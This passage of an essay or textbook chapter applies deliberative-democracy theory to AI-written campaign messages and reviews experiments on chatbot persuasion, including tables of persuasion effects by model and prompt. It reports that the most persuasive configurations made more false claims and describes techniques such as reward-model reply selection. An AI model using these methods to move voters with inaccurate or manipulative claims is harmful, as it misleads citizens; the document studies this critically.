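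Chambers describes two plebiscitary techniques, pandering and crafted talk. Politicians pander when they find out what voters already want and say it. They use crafted talk when they have already chosen a policy and use opinion research to find the words that will win support for it. Chambers takes the term "crafted talk" from the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, who interviewed American politicians and their staff and studied cases such as Bill Clinton's health care plan. She was struck by how consciously the politicians and staff set out to trigger biases. In Canada, focus groups led to advice that the government should defend its military involvement in Afghanistan with the word "hope" rather than "liberty". A campaign can do the same thing more cheaply by testing fifty versions of a sentence written by an AI system.

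Chambers warns that plebiscitary speech can be cool and calm. This matters for AI systems, which persuade largely by packing messages with factual claims. A message full of statistics looks more deliberative than a frightening one, but the campaign may have picked the statistics the same way it would pick a frightening picture.

Her definition is hard to apply, because King wanted to win support too, and readers can't tell from a text which of a speaker's aims came first. It is easier to ask what the audience can do after hearing a message. A good speech about the school levy would enable listeners to explain to a neighbour why the candidate wants it and what would count against it, whereas a message that only made them feel warmly about "investing in our children" would not.

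Bryan Garsten gives the fullest defence of rhetoric in *Saving Persuasion* (2006). He argues that to persuade people, a speaker must start from the opinions and feelings they already have and leave the judgement to them. A manipulator bypasses their judgement, while a panderer doesn't try to change it. Chambers borrows from him the idea that deliberative rhetoric engages "our capacity for practical judgment". If Garsten is right, fitting an argument to its audience can be a form of respect, and a candidate who explains the levy to shopkeepers in terms of shops is doing what a good speaker should.

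John Dryzek, another deliberative theorist, is more interested in whom rhetoric brings together. He distinguishes bonding rhetoric, which strengthens ties among people who have something in common, from bridging rhetoric, which reaches people who see things differently. King used bridging rhetoric when he appealed to white Americans through the Declaration of Independence. Dryzek doesn't condemn all bonding rhetoric, which may help a marginalised group speak for itself. But the mayoral candidate is trying to govern renters, shopkeepers and parents together. A letter to shopkeepers would bring them slightly closer to renters if it explained how new apartments would bring in customers, but not if it mentioned only the shopkeepers' rates.

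### Judging the system instead of the message

Mansbridge and colleagues proposed judging the democratic system as a whole. In their view, a good system helps people form preferences based on facts and reasons, encourages mutual respect, and gives everyone a fair chance to take part. No single part has to do all of this. A protest march, for example, may contain little reasoning but still bring a neglected problem into the debate.

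Habermas had allowed for this in what Chambers describes as a two-track model. Parliaments deliberate to make decisions, while the wider public talks without an agenda, discovers problems and passes them on. Habermas denied that the distance between speakers and audiences in the mass media makes the deliberative model inapplicable. He wanted the public sphere to produce "considered" opinions, those people hold after hearing the main arguments.

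On the systemic view, a one-sided leaflet may be as harmless as a defence lawyer's speech. The lawyer says only what helps her client, but the trial can still be fair because the jury also hears the prosecution, and both sides address the same charge in the same room. The published versions are each one-sided, but they meet these conditions reasonably well because a journalist or an opponent can compare them.

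Nobody can easily compare private messages in this way, and the political scientist David Altman (2026) sees this as the danger of AI campaigning in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*. He imagines a referendum on immigration in which a retiree sees a video about pensions, a young environmentalist sees one about overpopulation, and a liberal voter sees one about the mistreatment of women. Each has an argument to consider, but they have no common text to argue about. This is a forecast, and it concerns referendums rather than candidate elections. Voters will presumably still watch some of the same news. But his scenario shows that the systemic view depends on having a place where people can compare partial messages.

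A competitive democrat is satisfied if no side can dominate, but a deliberative democrat must also ask whether voters understand the choice any better after hearing both campaigns.

Campaigns can also use the systemic view as an excuse, since each can say that somebody else will provide the balance. The view demands more of them if we ask what would happen if every campaign behaved the same way. Voters would still have a lively argument to follow if every candidate published one-sided leaflets, but if candidates sent only private letters that left out whatever the recipient would dislike, very little would remain to correct those omissions.

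Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han doubt that deliberation is a complete model of democratic publics. They object to research on AI and democracy that concentrates on small assemblies of randomly chosen citizens reasoning together. They argue that most people form their political views as members of groups, and that lasting organisations such as parties, movements and associations teach people to bargain and accept losses because they expect to need each other again.

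Their example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota organisation that brings together churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and Black barbershops, among others. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim coalition and the barbershops supported the ruling. ISAIAH held together after difficult discussions among leaders who had spent years meeting and negotiating, and in 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation. Its members did not have to be disinterested or agree about abortion to work together.

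Farrell and Han suspect that AI microtargeting collects votes without building anything like this. Renters, shopkeepers and parents who each voted for their own third of a programme would have little reason to support one another once the levy bills arrived. Farrell and Han call this plausible but don't claim to have measured it. Their criticism also applies more to the small assemblies than to the theories of Habermas or Chambers, since Chambers herself complains that deliberative theorists have retreated from the mass public. Gutmann and Thompson also allow bargaining, if people can justify its use at some point in a deliberative process. So Farrell and Han don't refute the case for giving reasons, but they add a worry it doesn't cover, that a campaign could give every group excellent reasons and still build no lasting coalition.

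### What makes influence manipulative

Deliberative democrats all reject manipulation, which is roughly influence that works by means other than a person's sound judgement. Philosophers disagree about what those means are, and their answers affect which of the candidate's requests count as manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Other philosophers say manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, as subliminal advertising is supposed to do. Robert Noggle says the manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, whether by believing something false, feeling more or less than the situation deserves, or paying attention to the wrong things. In his original version, the influencer's own standards determine what counts as a mistake. If I frighten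 you about something I sincerely think you should fear, I am not manipulating you, even if I turn out to be wrong.

The private letter tells the shopkeeper about lower rates but leaves out the levy. He reasons well about what he receives, weighing a true statement about his bill and drawing a sensible conclusion from it. On the bypassing view, it is therefore difficult to say that the campaign manipulated him, even though it withheld information he needed.

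Noggle's account gives the opposite result. The candidate left out the levy because she knows it matters to shopkeepers, and she wants them to decide while thinking about only a third of the programme. The answer is less certain if the test is hidden influence. The recipient knows who sent the letter and what the sender wants from him, but not that his neighbours received different ones. Whether the campaign is exploiting his ignorance as a weakness depends on how broadly one reads the definition.

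Suppose the system fits messages to personality and infers from data that a renter is anxious. It tells her, truthfully, that her landlord could decline to renew her lease, that she might have to move by Christmas, and that the candidate will allow more apartments to be built. She doesn't know that the campaign chose those words because it had classified her as anxious, so the influence is hidden and targets a vulnerability. Susser and his colleagues' definition fits this kind of case best.

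If the letter disclosed that the campaign had picked its wording to suit a nervous reader, the influence would no longer be hidden, though it might frighten her just as much. On the bypassing view, whether the letter manipulates her depends on whether her fear responds to evidence. A real risk of losing her home is a reason to care about housing, and Young and Chambers are right that emotion and judgement can work together. But if the wording would move her equally whether the risk was one in three or one in a thousand, her judgement plays little part in her response.

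On Noggle's account, whether a letter manipulates a renter depends partly on how worried the candidate thinks the renter should be. This is hard to apply when an AI system writes the letter, because the candidate has never heard of this renter and has no opinion about the renter's lease. The letter's appeal to fear came from the system, which may have no opinion either. The nearest substitute is to ask what the candidate would think if she read the letter and knew the facts. If she would find it overblown, the letter is no better because she sent it without reading it.

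The chatbot is the least manipulative on all three accounts, but it could still count as manipulative on each. It has said what it is and whom it works for, but it may still adjust its approach with each reply without the voter seeing it, for example by dropping an argument that isn't working or becoming friendlier with someone who seems lonely. It engages her reason by arguing with her, but it can also produce claims faster than she can check them, and a voter who gives in because she can't keep up has not been convinced by the better argument. It can also mislead with true answers. If she asks about the levy, it might give the correct figure in half a sentence and then spend three paragraphs on the lower rates, which would be an attempt to misdirect attention in Noggle's sense.

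Deliberative democrats can judge the private letters without settling this dispute. Whether or not the letters count as manipulation, they fail the standard of publicity because they would lose much of their force if the shopkeepers could read what the parents received. Conversely, a campaign could broadcast a wildly exaggerated advertisement about crime to the whole city, hiding nothing about its source or content, and still manipulate people on Noggle's account.

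### Can a system without convictions give reasons?

Habermas held that anyone who argues in earnest claims to mean what she says. An AI system that writes in favour of the levy will write against it a minute later if the opponent asks. Whether such systems have anything like beliefs is disputed, but this one is plainly not arguing from a belief that the levy is right. It may therefore seem that the system can only imitate giving reasons.

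Human speechwriters are in a similar position. A professional may write a good speech for a policy she thinks mediocre, and listeners don't usually feel cheated when they learn that the candidate had help. If a levy would pay for forty teachers, that counts in its favour whoever wrote the sentence, and the shopkeeper can weigh it without knowing what the author thinks.

Sincerity matters more when a voter can't check what a candidate says. If she says that she has studied the school budget and sees no alternative, he has to take her word for it. He has reason to trust her word only if someone means it and will suffer if it proves false. That person is the candidate, not the speechwriter, because she adopts the speech when she reads it out. She can then be sincere or insincere about it, and voters can hold her to it for the next four years.

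Altman asks whom voters should hold accountable when an important campaign argument comes from an AI system. The answer is easy for the public speech, but harder for David Kloiber's letter about the wife who had never been a nurse. Kloiber was accountable for the letter because it went out in his name, but he could hardly have been sincere about a sentence he hadn't read. A candidate can accept responsibility for 50,000 messages in advance, but she can't mean each of them the way she means a speech.

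A human writer can also tell the candidate that an argument is bad, or refuse to write it. Not every speechwriter does this, and an AI system could be built to do it too. But if the system writes whatever a campaign orders, the campaign loses one person who might have objected, and at Kloiber's scale nobody else reads the result before the voter does.

So an AI system's lack of conviction doesn't by itself disqualify it from writing campaign messages. Deliberative democrats need a candidate who knows the arguments it produces on her behalf and will answer for them. She only has to read the speech and the published versions, but she would have to set limits on what the chatbot may promise, keep records, and treat its statements as her own.

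### Judging the five requests

The public speech satisfies publicity by its form, since everyone hears the same words and anyone can object. It may still be a bad speech by deliberative standards, because a speech that named all three policies without giving reasons for them would be public but plebiscitary. An AI system that helps with the speech should therefore help the candidate explain the levy, not just find a phrase that people like.

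The published versions also pass, although Habermas gives one reason for doubt. He wrote that a consensus reached through argument must rest on identical reasons, able to convince everyone in the same way, and here renters and shopkeepers may support the programme for different reasons. Other deliberative democrats accept such differences as a normal part of pluralism. Since every group can read the other versions, shopkeepers can learn why parents want the levy and judge whether it is fair. Tailoring may also make the programme more accessible, because a shopkeeper is more likely to understand a version that starts with something he knows about.

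The private versions fail mainly because they leave out policies. If the candidate sent each group a private letter that led with its favourite policy and then set out the other two, she would have given everyone the reasons they need. Outsiders couldn't easily check the letters, but putting copies on a website would mostly fix that. The omission is harder to excuse because it withholds from the shopkeeper the policy she would most need to justify to him.

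Messages fitted to personality usually fail the deliberative standard because the campaign selects a consideration that suits the recipient's temperament, whether or not it is a good reason to vote for anybody. A useful test is whether the campaign could explain in the message why this person received this wording. It could safely write "We are writing about apartments because you rent," but adding "We mentioned eviction because you scare easily" would undermine the letter's appeal. The objection is only to exploiting personality, since a campaign that infers somebody prefers short sentences and plain figures, and writes that way, would pass the test.

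The chatbot is harder to judge. It answers questions for as long as the voter likes, which Plato thought a democratic orator would never do. A shopkeeper who asks about the levy can learn in two minutes what the private letter left out, then raise the opponent's best argument and get a reply. Few voters ever get that from a candidate in person, and the chatbot meets the standards of accessibility and reply better than the speech does.

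But the campaign built the chatbot to win support. In a deliberation between equals, each side accepts that the other might be right. Here only the shopkeeper might change his mind, because the chatbot will defend the same programme however well he argues. A human canvasser is also there to win votes, but what she hears on the doorstep can make her doubt the programme, and she may tell the campaign that the levy is a mistake. On Chambers's definition, a system that a campaign has built to gain support is plebiscitary even when it converses politely.

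Gutmann and Thompson's tolerance of partisan motives offers a way to accept an openly partisan chatbot. If what matters is whether the campaign acts on its obligation to justify itself, the chatbot can qualify, provided that it answers the question the voter asked, tells a shopkeeper about the levy if he hasn't heard of it, and makes clear what information it lacks. The campaign would also have to read what voters tell the chatbot and be willing to revise its programme. Otherwise, a shopkeeper could prove to the chatbot that the levy would close his shop, and the candidate would never hear about it.

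## How far AI-written political messages change minds

Since 2024, researchers have tested AI persuasion on roughly 120,000 participants. The AI systems changed opinions largely by supplying factual claims, but false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. These results don't quite fit either Schumpeter's view that campaigns worked by repetition, pleasant association and evasion, or Habermas's ideal that the better argument should prevail.

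### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose the mayoral candidate wants to know whether her chatbot wins people over to the school levy. Asking the voters who used it would tell her little, because people who choose to talk to her chatbot probably liked her already. Researchers therefore ask everyone to rate the levy from 0 to 100, then randomly assign some people to talk to the chatbot and the rest to a control group, as in a campaign's message tests. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so the conversation is the only likely explanation for any later difference in their opinions.

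The control group often has a conversation too, about something unrelated to politics, so that both groups have spent their time typing to a machine. Everybody then rates the levy again. In simplified form, the researchers fit the equation

$$\text{after}_i = a + b\,\text{before}_i + s\,T_i + e_i,$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if person $i$ had the persuasive conversation and 0 if not, $e_i$ is whatever else affected that person's answer, and $s$ is the attitude shift. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise, because people's opinions differed before anybody tried to change them. Researchers usually report $s$ with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95 of 100 such experiments.

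An average shift of 10 points can mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Some researchers count supporters instead, so a 10-point effect means that ten more people in every hundred support the policy. The two measures aren't interchangeable, even though they look the same on a chart.

In a follow-up survey, researchers question the same people again weeks or months later to measure how much of the shift remains. The delay also helps because someone who has just spent ten minutes being argued with may give the answer the researchers seem to want, and that motive should be weaker half a year later.

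Most of these studies recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its users to take part in research. Payment nearly guarantees that participants will read the message, whereas a real leaflet may be thrown away unread. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they evidently didn't find the conversations very tedious. However, they had already agreed to take a survey, so they may have been more willing to engage than most voters would be.

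The experiments therefore measure a conversation's effect on the people who have it. To estimate the effect across a campaign, one has to multiply that figure by the share of voters who would have the conversation. If one in a hundred of the voters contacted talks to a chatbot, as in the Wisconsin court race, and the chatbot moves those who do by 10 points, the average shift among everyone contacted is a tenth of a point. This estimate assumes that volunteers are as easy to persuade as paid participants. Simon doubts this in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, because people outside a survey avoid sources they distrust and find reasons to discount what they don't want to hear.

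### From single messages to conversations

Early experiments showed each participant one piece of text. Hui Bai and colleagues, in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), and Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) both used models based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT. A 2024 study led by Hackenburg compared 24 models of different sizes, up to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. These studies established that AI-written text could shift political opinions, but not that it did so better than human writing. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang had pooled 121 experiments on persuasion by AI and human communicators and found no difference in their effect on attitudes.

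Later studies let participants reply to the AI. In the *Levers* experiments, some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o and others had a conversation with the model. The conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive, which implies that the message alone shifted opinion by about 7 points. The gap was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Levers* study was much larger and better able to detect a 3-point difference, so its result deserves more weight.

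So for the mayoral candidate, a short letter may have more than half the effect of her chatbot on each voter who pays attention, and the letter takes much less time to read.

### Policies, candidates and campaign ads

The *Levers* study remains the largest. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned 76,977 British adults to conversations with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points across the versions the researchers tested. A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

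Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. After three rounds of messages, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved less.

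Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. When their chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits.

Most Americans had held an opinion of Donald Trump for years, and probably few had thought as hard about psychedelics. The contrast supports the claim, in the competitive argument for persuasion, that voters often have no settled view for a campaign to override. It also suggests that persuasion has much less effect where they do have one. Voters' opinions of a little-known mayoral candidate, with a levy that nobody has discussed, are probably more like their opinions of psychedelics than their opinions of Trump.

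A shift of 2 to 4 points is larger than most campaigning achieves. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Bailey and Torres (2025) describe the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But this comparison involves different people in different studies, and an ad that works in a survey may work better or worse elsewhere.

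In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared a video with chatbot conversations in the first of two experiments, which together had 19,145 participants and covered seven models. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

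For the minimum wage, the other issue, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an adjusted figure for the video from an earlier experiment. They found an effect of 13.6 percentage points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video. The chatbots also wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, so they held people's attention for longer than the ads did. The result is still useful to a campaign comparing what each method achieves, but it doesn't show that the AI was more persuasive per minute.

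In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the newest models from four companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied with the issue and the side the model took. On the minimum wage alone, the gap between Claude and Grok was 6 points, too large to attribute to chance. Claude had also come first in August and Grok last or close to it, so the choice of supplier seems to matter. The models almost never refused to argue their assigned side, though Claude gave both sides in one conversation in the November study.

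### Against debaters and canvassers

An advertisement can't answer questions, so a skilled human persuader is a fairer comparison for a chatbot. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Three of their four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

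The researchers tried to make the human persuaders as strong as possible. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another group consisted of the ordinary participants who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more canvassing conversations in their careers.

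| Persuader | Attitude shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters were coached for eight hours. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, and their score rose by one point, which could be chance. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

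Among participants who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the persuasive effect had faded. Among those who answered, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Politeness to researchers can't easily explain an AI effect that lasted this long, but 2 points is small for fourteen minutes of a person's undivided attention.

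The contest favored the AI in some ways. It took place entirely in writing, between strangers, and the human persuaders had to type every message from scratch because the researchers had disabled pasting. Canvassers normally work face to face. A volunteer who has lived on a voter's street for twenty years may do better than either a chatbot or a world champion, but the experiments included no such volunteers.

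### From opinions to actions

Campaigns also need people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. People who had discussed the petition with an AI system were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

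The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best at changing people's minds about the petition but the worst at getting them to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

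Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. But they tested only eight strategies, whose effects on signing were similar, so a weak correlation would be hard to detect. They also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Campaign professionals call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. The finding implies that a chatbot can help a candidate without changing anyone's opinion of her.

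AI systems also outperformed the canvassers at fundraising, the canvassers' own job. In the preprint's last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraising firm had worked for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence. When participants received another £1 some months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Giving away part of an unexpected bonus, or signing a petition, is also much easier than voting against one's usual party.

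### What makes the conversations persuasive

Larger models persuade somewhat better. In the *Levers* experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point increase in its persuasive effect. But size predicted very little among models that companies had finished training in their own ways. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger. It also beat an earlier version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, by 3.5 points.

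The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o must come from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI doesn't publish enough for outsiders to say which part mattered, so Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of their own. Training models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no clear effect on how persuasive they were. The other method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

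This is message testing before every reply in a conversation. It added 2.3 points for openly available models, but an average of only 0.6 points for the companies' own models. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, catching up with the older GPT-4o.

A campaign can also change the prompt, the written instructions it gives a model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with prompts based on theories of persuasion. A prompt that called for facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, which involves asking people about their own experiences and listening without judgement. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

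The facts prompt increased the number of checkable claims in a conversation, as did most other factors that made models more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of attitude shift. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

The preprint on debaters contains the best experimental evidence that volume matters. An AI system normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while an elite debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about a debater's length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage, doing exactly as well as the coached debaters.

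The limits changed the length, speed and content of the replies at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Participants' ratings suggest that information mattered more than warmth. Those who talked to the slower AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how well it had understood them.

Chen and colleagues used the same facts prompt and found no overall benefit from it. In November 2025, the results were as follows.

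| Model | Plain prompt | Facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The figures are percentage-point increases in support for the model's side. Chen and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT, since GPT-4.1 also did worse with the facts prompt in August, when the estimates were more precise. The gains for Claude and Grok could be due to chance in both experiments.

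To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten features. Named sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Suggesting something the person could do, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person is already changing their mind, so these associations don't show what caused the change.

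The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, whereas Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the sources and figures were. A model can make thirty claims without naming a source. AI systems probably gain much of their advantage over people from how much they can say, but telling a particular model to include more facts may backfire.

### More claims, less truth

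In the *Levers* experiments, an AI system with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

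Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their data that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims in each conversation, and nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

The falsehoods don't appear to make the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict a larger shift in opinion after controlling for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation is that a model told to keep producing facts runs short of true ones that support its case.

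If each claim causes its share of the shift, about 0.3 points, a campaign could make its messages more accurate with little loss of persuasion. Removing the six or seven false claims would reduce the most persuasive system's effect by roughly 2 of its 16 points. Training on successful conversations also made models almost 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the later preprint, some AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion is a tendency of particular models and methods, so developers can reduce it.

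Voters can't easily tell when an AI makes inaccurate claims. In the preprint, how strongly participants felt that the AI had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and both were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stay factual, but in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this may be because the models' knowledge is unbalanced. Fact-checkers might also judge some kinds of claim more strictly than others, but a conservative candidate who uses such a system still has reason to check its output with particular care.

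### Are so many claims still reasons?

A deliberative democrat might approve of some of the chatbots' conduct, since they were polite, replied to what people said, and persuaded more by discussing policy than personality. But Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the ideal of the better argument requires people to be able to consider reliable information about many positions. The chatbots supplied a great deal of information about one position, and some of it was wrong.

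A false claim can still give someone a sensible reason to change his mind. If a shopkeeper learns from an apparently well-informed source that the levy will pay for forty teachers, he can reasonably think better of it, and the campaign is at fault if the claim is false. But his new opinion depends on whether the claim is true, which he can't tell and the campaign may not have checked. Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts only when they have some independent ground for trusting them, and a fluent reply that arrives in under a second doesn't provide that ground.

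Even when every claim is true, a voter may hear too many to judge. Thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about fourteen minutes is one every 23 seconds, with no extra time to think about them. How much this matters to a deliberative democrat depends on why large numbers of claims persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle that question. Perhaps each claim carries a little weight. Perhaps a longer list is more likely to include the one consideration that matters to the voter, which a good human advocate also looks for. Or the voter may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, and so could be persuaded without weighing any of them. An experiment that added true but irrelevant facts to a conversation would help to separate these explanations.

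Chen and colleagues found that people changed their opinions less in conversations where the chatbot admitted uncertainty or trade-offs, or directly challenged what they had said. The candidate owes the shopkeeper an account of the levy's costs as well as its benefits. If admitting trade-offs makes the chatbot less persuasive, a campaign that trains it only to persuade will also train it to leave out the costs.

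For competitive democrats, the findings weaken Schumpeter's view that information is wasted on voters. Paid participants, at least, responded more to facts about policy than to stories or appeals to their values. Schumpeter may still be right about people who ignore campaign text messages. The advertising methods he described may also work better for getting people to act, since information was the weakest of the strategies for collecting signatures.

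Competitive theories of democracy depend on rivals to expose falsehoods, but rivals don't see a chatbot's conversations with voters. An opponent can rebut six false statements made in a public speech, but a chatbot can make six different false statements to each person it talks to. Rebuttal by rivals is therefore weakest against the method that seems to persuade best. Publishing the conversations, with names removed, would partly restore rivals' ability to respond.

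Competitive democrats can find it somewhat reassuring that the effects fade quickly. An opponent who reaches the same voters a few months later will find that their views have almost returned to what they were. But a campaign that knows this will hold its conversations in the last days before the vote, when opponents have less time to respond.

The slowed-down AI is worth considering as a design for the candidate's chatbot. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, few enough that a voter might follow them and a small staff might check them afterwards. It still moved opinion as far as the coached debaters did, though about 4 points less per person than the full-speed version.

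## Targeting: what it adds and what is objectionable about it

Critics of AI campaigning often assume that a message written for one voter will persuade her much better than one written for everyone, and some experiments seem to support this. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was more persuasive in debates when it had a few facts about its opponents. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the wording suited their personality. Ben Tappin and colleagues matched video ads to viewers, which according to MIT News' *Study* (2023) worked as much as 70% better than showing everyone the best single ad.

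Other researchers found little or no gain from targeting. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader, and its messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle and colleagues got the same result on two other issues. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation.

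Most of the disagreement comes from the way the researchers set up their tests.

| Source | Basis for fitting the message | Comparison | Setting | Gain from fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts, such as age and party | GPT-4 without the facts | Ten-minute written debate | Moderate but uncertain |
| Simchon and colleagues | One personality trait | Ads that fitted less well | Single ads, rated by readers | Small |
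| MIT News | One to four traits, plus earlier test results | The best single ad | One video | Up to 70% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine traits | Generic text | One 200-word text | None found |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political answers | Generic text | One text | None found |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | The same AI without the data | Conversation | 0.43 points |

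### Why the experiments disagree

A tailored message can look effective because it is compared with a bad one, so Hackenburg and Margetts used two comparison messages. They recruited 8,587 Americans and had GPT-4 write arguments on one of four issues. Some people read an argument tailored to their own traits, some read a generic one, and others read one tailored to traits they didn't have. The correctly tailored arguments shifted opinion by 4.8 points, the generic ones by 6.2 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. Only the difference between the generic and wrongly tailored arguments was statistically significant.

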